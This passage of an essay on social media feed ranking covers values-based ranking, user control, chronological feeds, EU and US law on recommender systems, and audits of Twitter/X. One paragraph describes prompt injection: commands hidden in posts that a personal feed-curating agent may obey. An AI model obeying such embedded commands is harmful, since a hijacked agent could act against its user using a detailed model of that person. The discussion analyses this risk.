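The weight people gave a value depended on which other values they were offered. On a scale from −1 to 1, people who saw equality as part of a single list gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more options chose more exact ones, such as compassion and broad-mindedness. The average weight for "adherence to norms" also fell, from about zero to −0.30. The researchers assigned people at random, so the two groups presumably held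 similar values. A platform that wanted its users' feeds to favour equality less could apparently achieve some of that by adding values close to equality to the list.

Whoever writes the list of values that users choose from makes part of the choice for them. Alexandria opens with five suggested values and then recommends others similar to those the user picks. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that the starting set may influence which values people explore next. They would like a "marketplace of values" to which communities could add their own, but they leave open whether a committee should vet the additions or communities should be free to add anything that breaks no rules.

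### When everyone chooses alone

Participants in the Alexandria experiment received $5 to adjust their settings, but most social media users have no such incentive. Lazar and colleagues say that usually only a small minority of users touch the controls they are given, and admit that there is no easy way to give people more say without giving them more work. Writing a sentence takes less effort than adjusting 78 sliders, and copying a friend's request on Threads takes even less. But if one user in twenty writes a request, the other nineteen still see a feed ranked by the company's default.

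Some users who make the effort to customize their feeds will ask for things that are bad for other people. A user could set tolerance and compassion to the minimum, or ask an agent for posts that make the other party's voters look stupid. An obedient agent would supply contemptuous posts more efficiently than an engagement-ranked feed, which has to guess what the user wants.

The few people researchers have observed mostly asked for the opposite. On average, those with Alexandria's full library gave more weight to compassion and broad-mindedness, and in the slider study, posts about other people's welfare gained the most. But the participants were paid, took part in short sessions, and knew that researchers were collecting their settings. It is also hard to tell from an average what a minority would choose, and a few people can make a public conversation unpleasant.

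Even people who choose harmless values could end up with narrower feeds. Values correlate with politics, so a conservative who asks for tradition and a liberal who asks for concern for all humanity may each get mostly their own side's posts. Kolluri and colleagues call this a "values-based filter bubble", and at least one study has found signs that ranking by stated preference narrows what people see. Alexandria can't easily correct for this narrowing because it scores posts one at a time. The team had to leave "diversity of content" out of the library because a single post can't show whether a feed is diverse.

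The agent that Lazar and colleagues propose would do better here, because it keeps a record of the recent feed and could follow an instruction to include good arguments from the other side. They also think the worry about bubbles is exaggerated, since people can already shut themselves into a narrow circle online and most don't. This is only partly reassuring, because staying in a bubble now takes effort, and an agent could do the filtering for them.

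Jahanbakhsh and colleagues would limit how far users can reduce a value in their own feeds. A platform might set the minimum at some percentile of what the whole population sees. With a minimum at the tenth percentile, someone who wanted no tolerant posts would still get as many as a person who sees fewer of them than nine users in ten. A platform could also mix in posts that go against the user's values but that people broadly appreciate, which is a form of bridging. Either measure might work, though both let somebody else limit the user's choice.

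If one company supplied the agent through which people read everything, that company might have more influence than any single platform has now. Lazar and colleagues concede that agents could become "another vector for more fine-grained control of users' lives" by technology companies, but they hope that open models and competition regulators will prevent this.

Outsiders could also take control of the agent. A language model receives both posts and instructions as text, so someone can hide a command in a post and the agent may obey it, which is called prompt injection. Lazar and colleagues write that no current system is immune, and that a hijacked agent could draw on a detailed model of its user. They consider the threat serious but not clearly worse than what people already face on platforms. They may be underestimating it, since an agent that acts in someone's name does more damage than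 a feed that shows them a bad post.

User choice offers the least to people harmed by other users, since they have no say in those users' settings. Lazar and colleagues partly address this. Their agent would use "relevant societal values" as well as the user's own, and they say that policy can forbid "pathological designs". These additions are sensible, but someone has to choose the societal values, and that can't be left to each user alone.

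### Deciding together

Suppose everyone would prefer a calmer political debate but also enjoys some mockery every day. Anyone who gives up the mockery loses the fun and makes no measurable difference to the debate. So they all keep it, and the debate stays as it is. If they could vote on a setting for everyone, they might well choose a calmer one.

Lazar and colleagues accept this reasoning as an objection to engagement ranking, which they say reproduces collective failures that most users would have rejected in advance. The same reasoning applies to personal agents, because a feed that perfectly follows each user's stated wishes will still miss things people would choose only if others chose them too.

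The group that decides can be small. Mastodon, a network of separate servers, lets people join one whose rules on curation and moderation suit them. Kolluri and colleagues imagine a community such as a Reddit forum building a feed for its own members, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention proposals to give decisions to community juries. People can leave a small community if they dislike its rules. But a community devoted to contempt would choose a feed that promotes it, so letting communities decide does little for outsiders. An assembly of citizens drawn by lot could set a large platform's default for a whole country. The assembly would have to consider outsiders, but its decision would also bind the people who lost the vote.

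Any collective choice is open to the charge of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. The charge is fair when a default demotes celebrity gossip because readers ought to want something better, but much weaker when it demotes threats, because that protects the person threatened. Paternalists can also be wrong about what is good for people. For example, an experiment found that hiding toxic posts, which might seem kind to readers, left them more anxious and depressed.

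Covert influence on political attitudes is a more serious worry. Some value rankings aim to change how people feel about their political opponents, and the feeds in Stray's six-month trial slightly changed those feelings. Many people would welcome less hatred between parties, but whoever can reduce it this way could also try to make voters favor a particular candidate. Even a shift too small for any voter to notice could matter in a close election.

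These tools would work equally well for whoever controls them. Schwartz's 19 values include tradition, lawfulness, respect and societal security. A government that wanted an obedient public could order a platform to give those four more weight in everyone's feed, and the engineers would only have to change a few numbers. The anti-democratic attitudes scale could be abused in the same way, because one of its eight items is support for undemocratic candidates. A ruling party that got to define "undemocratic" could apply the word to the opposition.

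Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise the risk that platforms or governments could use their method to force values on people, and promise to discuss safeguards. But the limits they propose apply only to users. Bernstein and his co-authors want designers to choose a feed's values openly, but this would not stop a government that is willing to impose its values publicly.

One partial safeguard would be to allow only rules that treat opponents alike. A rule against calls for violence passes this test if it demotes a Republican's threat exactly as far as an identical threat from a Democrat. If one party's supporters make more threats, the rule will still demote more of their posts, and they will call it biased. Satisfying them would require weakening the rule for everyone or applying it unequally. But the test does exclude the crudest abuses, including any ranking that favours a candidate by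 name.

### Consent, disclosure and opting out

Perhaps legitimate ranking differs from manipulation in that users know about it, have agreed to it and can leave. Lazar and colleagues describe manipulation as communication that compromises people's agency, and secrecy is a common way to do that. A useful test is therefore whether the ranking would still work if the platform disclosed it. If a platform told its users that it was showing them fewer insults aimed at the other party, the change would probably still have much of its effect, because a calmer feed doesn't depend on deceiving them. A feed that secretly favoured one candidate would probably become much less effective once people heard about it.

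Users need to be able to understand what a platform discloses. X has published its weights, but few of its users could tell from a table of weights how the feed affects them. An agent that explains itself in ordinary language is easier to follow, but its explanation may be wrong. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written reasoning isn't yet perfectly faithful to how it reached its answer.

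Meaningful consent to a feed's ranking is hard to get. A user who has never opened the settings has given little consent to how posts are ranked. If people are asked after a year of use, the feed may have shaped their answers, as it shaped users' tastes in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. It would be better to ask people before they start using the feed, and again after a few weeks without the ranking.

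Even when users have a real right to opt out, whoever sets the default keeps most of the power. Suppose a government makes a platform with 100 million users rank posts to favour lawfulness and respect, announces the change, and lets anyone switch it off. If 5% do so, the government still influences what 95 million people read. It has hidden nothing and compelled no reader, so "manipulation" may be the wrong word, but it still should not have set the default. Consent, disclosure and the ability to opt out can show that a ranking isn't deceptive, but they don't show that the right people chose it.

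The right to opt out should also depend on whom a rule protects. Readers should be able to switch off a rule that exists for their own benefit. But if a rule demotes threats to protect their targets, letting people who enjoy threats switch it off would defeat its purpose. A public process could therefore set a list of limits that protect other people, and users could control everything else, starting from a default that the company has to disclose. The list would have to stay short, because nearly every political opinion has opponents who say it harms somebody.

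Engagement ranking does poorly on the same tests. Hardly anyone on X agreed to the weights in its formula, and users can't change them. Someone who calls value ranking manipulative but accepts engagement ranking needs a further reason. The best one is probably that engagement ranking has no political aim. A company trying to collect replies changes attitudes by accident, while one trying to change attitudes can choose which to change. That is a reason to watch value ranking more closely, though people whose attitudes have changed by accident didn't consent either. On X and Instagram, at least, they can switch to a chronological feed.

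## The case for switching personalised ranking off, and what the law requires

A chronological feed avoids much of the argument about who should choose a feed's values, because nobody has to define caring or hostility. Some critics of engagement ranking want platforms to make such a feed the default. Lawmakers have mostly asked for a slightly different feed, one that doesn't use data about the person reading it.

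### Order by time

Users can predict the order of a chronological feed because the newest post from the accounts they follow should be at the top. On X's For You feed, two posts can change places because the model rates a viewer as a fifth of a percentage point more likely to reject one of them, and no user could notice or dispute that.

Without personalised ranking, the software also needs very little information about the reader. It needs a list of the accounts they follow, but not a record of how long they looked at an ex-partner's photographs. A company might still collect such records to sell advertising, but it could no longer say that the feed depends on them.

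With personalised ranking off, a feed has no objective to tune, which should appeal to anyone who distrusts the people doing the tuning. An owner can't raise a weight to get a bigger audience for his own posts, and a government can't demand new weights to make the public more respectful. There is also no ranking system being rewarded for moving users towards tastes that produce more clicks. Value ranking can't offer the same protection, however good the values are.

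For a lawmaker, the best argument for requiring chronological feeds is probably that a regulator can enforce the rule. An inspector could follow 50 accounts from a test phone, note when each one posts, and compare those times with the order of the feed. Any post out of order would be a violation, and the inspector wouldn't need the company's code or cooperation. If the rule instead required feeds to support users' wellbeing, each side could hire experts and argue for years about whether a platform had complied. These advantages don't depend on whether chronological feeds make people happier or less hostile, which only experiments can show.

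The main objection to a chronological feed is that time is a poor guide to what is worth reading. Ovadya argued in his Belfer Center post that such a feed is itself a simple recommendation system, one that rewards whoever posts most. Suppose someone follows 100 accounts, of which 98 post once a day and two post 50 times. The two busy accounts write just over half of the 198 daily posts. If the posts are spread evenly over the day and the user reads the newest 35 each evening, about 18 will come from those two accounts. The user will miss anything more than about four and a quarter hours old, including a friend's post that morning announcing the birth of her baby.

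Ovadya also doubted that chronological feeds would do much to reduce political division. WhatsApp and other messaging services show messages chronologically, and he saw significant signs in Kenya, India and Brazil that they share many of the problems of engagement-ranked platforms. A chronological feed stops promoting sensational posts but does nothing to counter the attention they attract in any order.

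A platform can fix part of this without building a profile of anyone. If it showed at most two posts a day from each account, the feed in the example would shrink to 102 posts, and the newest 35 would go back more than eight hours. An inspector could still check the feed. Defenders of chronological feeds should probably accept such a limit, even though it makes the feed slightly less purely chronological.

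On platforms where people mostly watch strangers, such as TikTok, a feed of the newest videos from everyone would be unwatchable. When EU law required TikTok to offer a feed without personalisation in 2023, the company said it would show videos that were popular in the user's area and around the world. This is still a form of engagement ranking, but it uses everybody's reactions instead of predicting one person's, so a quarrel that a million people joined would rank high. Switching off personalisation stops the platform from using a person's profile to rank their feed, but the feed will still be ranked by engagement unless the platform switches to another criterion, such as time.

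### Europe's option without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms choose how they rank content. Article 27 requires them to explain in plain language, in their terms and conditions, which criteria matter most in their recommendations and why. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess every year how their systems might harm, for example, elections, civic debate, fundamental rights and children's wellbeing, and to take reasonable steps against the risks they find. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

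An alternative feed is worth little if users can't find it or have to keep choosing it. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the personalised feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users easy access to a feed without profiling and to remember their choice. Meta said it would appeal.

The Commission took longer to address ranking. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned paid verification badges, the advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to the risks of the company's recommender systems, including the switch to one based on Grok. The following month it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design is addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised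 recommendations. It suggested that TikTok would have to adapt its recommender. TikTok can contest this view, which is not a ruling.

The duty on risk comes closest of these to requiring value ranking. A platform that has to reduce its harm to civic debate may need to decide which posts cause that harm. The EU leaves that decision to the platform, but the Commission judges whether the platform has done enough.

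### What the cases against Meta changed

In the United States, states and families have sued platforms for harming children. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its services. The jury set civil penalties of $375 million. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). He compared the company's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution.

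Biedscheid ordered a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, or about three hours a day, and required warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. These measures apply only in New Mexico, and Meta said it would appeal. He did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, because Meta's competitors use them too and restricting only Meta would harm the company. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026), drawing on a CNBC report, adds that he saw possible conflicts with the First Amendment and with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. His point about competitors is an argument for legislation, which can bind every platform at once.

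The day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). Juries in such cases can award money but don't redesign products. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on August 10 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let about 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without ruling on Section 230.

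The biggest case, over the states' claims against Meta, went to trial in federal court on August 18, and eight days later Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (2026) reports that the judge approved the deal the same day. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The guaranteed minimum is $12.1 billion, according to New Jersey's attorney general, cited in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*. The rest depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting matching restrictions and making their own payments, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center.

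The settlement requires Meta to offer users under 18 a chronological feed without personalisation, which parents can make the default. Meta must also hide like counts from these users and pay for an independent auditor. Unless a parent changes the settings, users under 18 are limited to two hours a day and have no access between midnight and 6am.

None of these outcomes requires Meta to change how its personalised feed ranks posts. The settlement comes closest, because a court can enforce it, but it gives adults nothing new, and teenagers will see the same ranking as before unless they or their parents change the settings.

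### California's restriction on feeds for minors

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) goes further than requiring an option to switch personalised ranking off. It bars a platform from giving an "addictive feed" to anyone it knows to be a minor, unless a parent has given verifiable consent. Parents must be able to limit a child's time on such a feed, and the default limit is one hour a day. By January 2027, platforms must follow state rules for assessing whether a user is a minor.

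The law defines an addictive feed as one that selects or prioritises other users' posts based even partly on information that the viewer has provided or that is associated with the viewer or their device. It makes exceptions for searches, private messages, and posts or accounts that the viewer has expressly asked for. The definition doesn't depend on whether the feed is addictive or increases engagement. A platform could apparently comply while showing every child in California the day's hundred most quarrelsome posts, but it would need a parent's consent to use a child's history to choose calming posts at bedtime.

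NetChoice, a trade group that includes Meta and Google, challenged the law. Judge Edward Davila declined to block the feed rules in December 2024, and the Ninth Circuit mostly agreed with him in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), though it blocked a separate rule on like counts. The appeals judges thought a court would have to examine each company's feed to see whether it conveyed the platform's own message or reflected users' preferences. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect every feed it offers.

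The companies relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about laws in Texas and Florida that restricted how platforms moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that choosing and arranging other people's speech is expression, which the First Amendment protects. But she said in a footnote that the decision did not address feeds that respond only to how users behave, without regard to any standards for content. Justice Amy Coney Barrett separately asked whether the First Amendment might apply differently to an algorithm that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

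Davila ruled against the three companies on August 5, 2026, in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California). All three had said that their feeds express a message, roughly that the user will find these posts interesting. Davila replied that nobody at the companies decides what is interesting. A model determines that from the user's history, so the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". Employees did choose to maximise engagement, but in his view this choice conveys no message either.

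Davila contrasted personalisation with content moderation. When YouTube prohibits posts that promote voter suppression, the company has judged those posts to be bad, so the decision has what he called a "moral valence". A personalised feed full of cat videos doesn't imply that the company's leaders favour cat videos. He also thought that platforms could separate the two, removing or demoting objectionable posts under their own rules without using users' data to rank the feed.

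The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could change the result. Later in August he refused to suspend enforcement during the appeal because the companies hadn't shown that complying would cause them irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reported that the companies asked the appeals court in September to block enforcement.

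Techdirt (2026), a site that covers technology law, called the reasoning backwards. Publishers of tabloids and pulp fiction also choose what they expect to excite their customers, and nobody thinks they lose their rights for lack of a moral purpose. This is a good objection. The best answer is that a tabloid editor reads the story before printing it, while a ranking system can place a post by comparing people's histories, without judging what the post means. EPIC and a group of legal scholars made this point in a brief that Davila quotes, which says the companies' choices "evaluate users, not messages". The answer gets weaker when platforms use language models to read posts, as X does.

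Techdirt also argues that moderation can't be cleanly separated from ranking, because platforms demote many posts that they don't remove, and they do it inside the ranking system. X's code fits this description, since it adjusts some scores for what a post contains. But the two are easier to separate in a formula than Techdirt suggests, even if the same software handles both. SB 976 restricts the use of the viewer's data, so a platform could drop its predictions about the viewer and keep a penalty that applies to a post in everyone's feed.

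Its other complaint is that Davila gives more protection to deleting speech than to promoting it. That isn't quite right, because his distinction depends on why a platform promotes a post. Under his reasoning, a platform would have a good claim to protection if it promoted a post because its staff thought it admirable, but not if it did so because a model predicted that a particular user would watch it.

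### Whether ranking by values would be speech

If that line holds, a platform that ranks by values it has chosen should have more constitutional protection than one that ranks by engagement. Suppose Meta demoted posts using Jia and colleagues' measure of support for partisan violence. People at Meta would have picked the value, adopted written rules that define it, and applied them to every post, whoever was reading. In Davila's terms, they would have filled in the blank themselves. This would be hard to distinguish from demoting posts under community standards, the kind of choice *Moody* protects.

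In *Moody*, Barrett also asked whether a human being would have made the choice if a platform's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and left the tool to decide what was hateful. A one-line instruction to favour "kind" posts looks much like her example. A codebook that staff have written, tested against human ratings and revised leaves far less for the model to decide. Researchers want such codebooks for accuracy, but the codebooks might also help a company show that the judgement is its own.

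When users set the values, the platform could hardly claim the ranking as its own message. If Maya moves a slider to ask for more caring, the company has expressed no view about caring. Her feed again reflects her, but through what she says she wants instead of what she does. Maya might claim a right to receive the posts she has asked for, but Davila gave that argument little weight when the companies raised it for their users, since minors can still search for whatever they like. Calvert (2026) objects in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* that the ruling makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently.

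If Maya were 15, SB 976 might prevent a platform from offering her the sliders without a parent's consent, because her settings are information she has provided. The exception for express requests covers particular posts and creators, and a general request for more caring may not qualify. Yet the platform could rank posts for caring in every teenager's feed without asking them, as long as it also stopped using their histories to gather the candidate posts. A law meant to protect young people from being steered could therefore give a company more freedom than they have to choose the values used to rank their feeds.

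Even if an engagement-ranked feed isn't the platform's speech, and replacing it wouldn't silence the platform, it doesn't follow that a government could order platforms to rank by values. Techdirt has a similar fear, that the government could dictate what companies recommend, but forbidding a method of ranking is very different from prescribing what the ranking should favour. Davila stressed that SB 976 doesn't require platforms to carry any particular message. A law that made them promote tolerance would require them to carry one, and would force them to produce the kind of value-laden selection that he treats as expression.

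Supreme Court precedent weighs against such a law. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court struck down a Florida statute that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised. In *Moody*, Kagan wrote that Texas could not change the mix of posts on private platforms to suit its idea of a better balance, and warned against governments pursuing their "own conception of speech nirvana". A legislature that required feeds to promote more tolerance, or more respect for tradition, would be doing much the same in pursuit of a different ideal.

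The people who write the posts also have rights, and an order to demote intolerant posts would burden their speech because of the opinions in it. In *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a city's ban on certain bigoted "fighting words" because it singled out disfavoured views, even though governments may generally ban fighting words. A state therefore couldn't choose what appears in a feed just by arguing that the feed isn't the platform's own speech.

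These protections might be harder to use than they look. Users seldom know when a platform has demoted a post, so usually it is the platforms that have the evidence to sue, as well as the money. If courts hold that a feed isn't the platform's speech, platforms lose their most direct argument. A state that had a subject demoted could also use Davila's answer and say that anyone interested can still search for it. That answer shouldn't succeed where a law targets particular views, but the risk is a reason for courts to be careful about how widely they apply his reasoning.

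A law that required platforms to offer a choice of rankings, without saying which values those rankings should serve, would be easier to defend in court. It could still be open to challenge, depending on its details. Davila himself blocked a part of SB 976 that would have compelled platforms to disclose information, so an American version of the EU's duty to explain ranking might also be blocked.

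Companies could face expensive lawsuits if their ranking counts as their own speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "blackout challenge" video was TikTok's own speech, and that Section 230 therefore didn't protect it from a lawsuit over a girl's death. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the American law firm Crowell, says such cases assume a trade-off, in which a platform that adds more of its own expression gains First Amendment protection but loses some immunity under Section 230. Davila's order casts doubt on whether courts will apply that trade-off consistently. If they do, a company that adopted value ranking would be harder for a state to regulate but easier for an injured user to sue.

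## Whether engagement ranking causes the harms blamed on it

Much of the case for regulating feeds rests on the factual claim that ranking by engagement harms people. For this to be true of political hostility, the ranking has to show people more hostile posts than another order would, those posts have to change how readers feel, and the change has to last long enough to affect what they think of their opponents. Researchers have mostly tested these steps separately, and the evidence is strongest for the early ones.

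An audit compares the posts in a person's ranked feed with those the same person would see in another order. It can measure amplification, but not whether anyone's attitudes change. A randomised experiment can measure attitudes by changing some users' feeds and leaving the rest as they were. Neither method can show what happens when a platform changes everyone's feed at once, and most of the evidence on that comes from inside the companies.

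### What Twitter's ranking added

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline, covering the page so that nobody saw the tweets early. At the same time, they fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed.

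Participants then rated all of these tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged whether its author was hostile to the other side, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

The table compares Twitter's ranking with chronological order in standard deviations, which measure how much each outcome varied in the chronological timelines.

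| Outcome | Difference under Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

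Twitter's ranking added hostility to timelines that already had plenty of it. According to an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the political tweets that the ranking chose expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% of the political tweets in the chronological timeline.

Engagement ranking raised the share of political tweets that came from the reader's opponents from 11% to 16%, while tweets from the reader's own side barely changed. So these effects didn't come from isolating people with their own side. The tweets people saw from their opponents may not have shown those opponents at their best, though.

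The last two rows of the table bear on the defence that engagement reveals what people want. Ranking by engagement keeps people on the service longer, but users only slightly preferred the tweets it chose to the latest ones from accounts they followed, and for political tweets they preferred the latest ones.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by their answers to that last question, counting "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The new top ten contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the tweets Twitter chose. But nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and the new order did not significantly improve how readers felt about their opponents.

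Tweets could get only three possible scores, so many tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, hostility fell a great deal and readers no longer saw a larger share of tweets from their own side. This didn't lower the ratings of the tweets users saw, since it only affected choices between tweets they had rated equally. This small test supports the argument that a feed could become less nasty with little loss to users, although the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person, and Twitter's ranking had picked half of them.

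The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users generally, and people don't normally answer questions about every tweet they read. The comparison with a chronological feed may also understate the effects of ranking, because participants had found some of the accounts they followed through the ranked feed, and those accounts may have learned to write what it rewards. The audit measured feelings seconds after each tweet, and those feelings may have faded within hours.

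### Posts that people answer but don't agree with

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested whether X's ranking favours the values its users hold. They studied 715 American users in September and October 2024, using only posts from accounts each person followed. A language model labelled the posts with Schwartz's 19 values, which were also used for the sliders in Jahanbakhsh's system. The researchers then worked out which values made a post more likely to reach the For You feed.

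They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the values in the posts, using a rank correlation that, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1.

| Compared with the user's own values | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.302 |
| Values that X amplified, all users | −0.150 |
| Values that X amplified, Democrats | −0.229 |
| Values that X amplified, Republicans | −0.041 |

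People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X then promoted the posts that fitted those values less well. The overall correlation between promotion and fit is weak but unlikely to be chance (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132). A replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037), for whom the ranking was roughly neutral. Both groups overestimated how well X's choices matched their values.

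The values X promoted most were lawfulness, societal security and tradition, and it demoted caring, responsibility and concern for nature. These results don't measure anger, since a post demanding safer streets expresses societal security whether its author is calm or furious. The study therefore can't show by itself that X promotes ragebait, although much of the coverage described it as showing this.

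The researchers also recorded what participants liked, reposted and replied to over the next 24 hours. Participants tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like. The researchers suggest that if Democrats argue with posts they dislike, X may end up showing them more of those posts.

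This explanation fits what is known about the formula, but it is based on little data. The value labels covered 961 acts of engagement by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the explanation depends on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say it still needs a causal test with more data. They also found that the most popular posts across X expressed values closer to Republicans', which could produce much of the gap between the parties even if Democrats never replied to anyone.

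Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the paper, reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's own figures show that users are less likely to like or repost such content, and likes and reposts make up the great majority of engagement. The problem comes from one rare reaction that X chose to weight heavily.

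X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, more or less agreed with the study. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of ragebait and that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content", according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Bier said this was no longer true. In July 2026, X had given the reply predictor what Bier called a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which supposedly cut ragebait about tenfold.

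The weights X published that August do include a bonus for replies between people who follow each other, but it adds 15 to the weight instead of multiplying it by 15. A likely quarrel with a stranger still raises a post's score ten times as much as an equally likely like, and the post drops down the feed only because friends' posts move above it. X has released no data that could be used to check the tenfold figure. Still, someone who helped run the product has said that the mechanism was real and that changing a weight reduced it, which is more than an outside audit could establish.

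### Turning the ranking off

During the 2020 American election, academics and Meta researchers ran the best-known experiments on whether ranking changes attitudes. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) reports samples of 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Meta could refuse a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they wrote.

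People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But their views on issues, their dislike of the other party and their political knowledge did not detectably change.

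In a companion experiment, the team removed reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds. This cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%, according to Scimex. Polarization again did not change, but participants knew less about the news, because more of what people reshare comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

These results did a lot to persuade researchers that critics had exaggerated the power of ranking. But in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranked feed around the election, some of them to suppress false claims of voter fraud. The ranked feed in the experiment was therefore not the one people normally had, and the original paper didn't report the changes.

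Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% in this period. The experiment had found that such content was 40.9% less common in ranked feeds than in chronological ones, or about 59 items for every 100. Without a 24% cut, the ranked feed would have had about 78, which is still fewer than the chronological feed, but by 22% instead of 41%. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and their dates only partly overlap.

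Because of the emergency changes, the experiment compared a chronological feed with a version of Facebook's feed that was meant to be less harmful than usual. A comparison with the ordinary feed might have given a different result for polarization.

### Turning it on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran the experiment in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026) without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to stay on either the For You feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand, so the team could study the effects of starting to use the ranking as well as stopping. The figures are percentage-point differences from people who stayed on their old feed.

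| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the right column are. Neither affective polarization nor people's support for a party changed.

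The ranked feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, but only 3% more liberal ones. Posts from news organisations were 58% less common, and posts from political activists were 27% more common. People who switched the ranking on began to follow some of the conservative activists it showed them, and their chronological feeds then had 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. That may be why switching the ranking off had no effect. Those participants had presumably followed such accounts long before, and still saw their posts in the chronological feed.

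The difference may also arise because the people who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it, and such people may react to a ranked feed differently from everyone else. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that a trait that is harder to observe, such as a desire for control, might explain it.

Whether the shift counts as a harm depends partly on the reader's politics. It's also unclear how much of the shift was caused by ranking for engagement. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, which is what an engagement objective would produce. But the experiment tested X's whole system, including anything else its owner and engineers had built into it. An earlier study found that the ranking favoured right-wing content years before Musk bought the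 company, so his preferences can't be the whole explanation either.

### Amplification without a change of heart

Milli's audit and Gauthier's experiment took place on the same platform within a few months of each other, and their findings can both be right. The tweets selected by the ranking made people in the audit feel worse about the other side, but weeks of using the ranked feed did not change affective polarization in the experiment.

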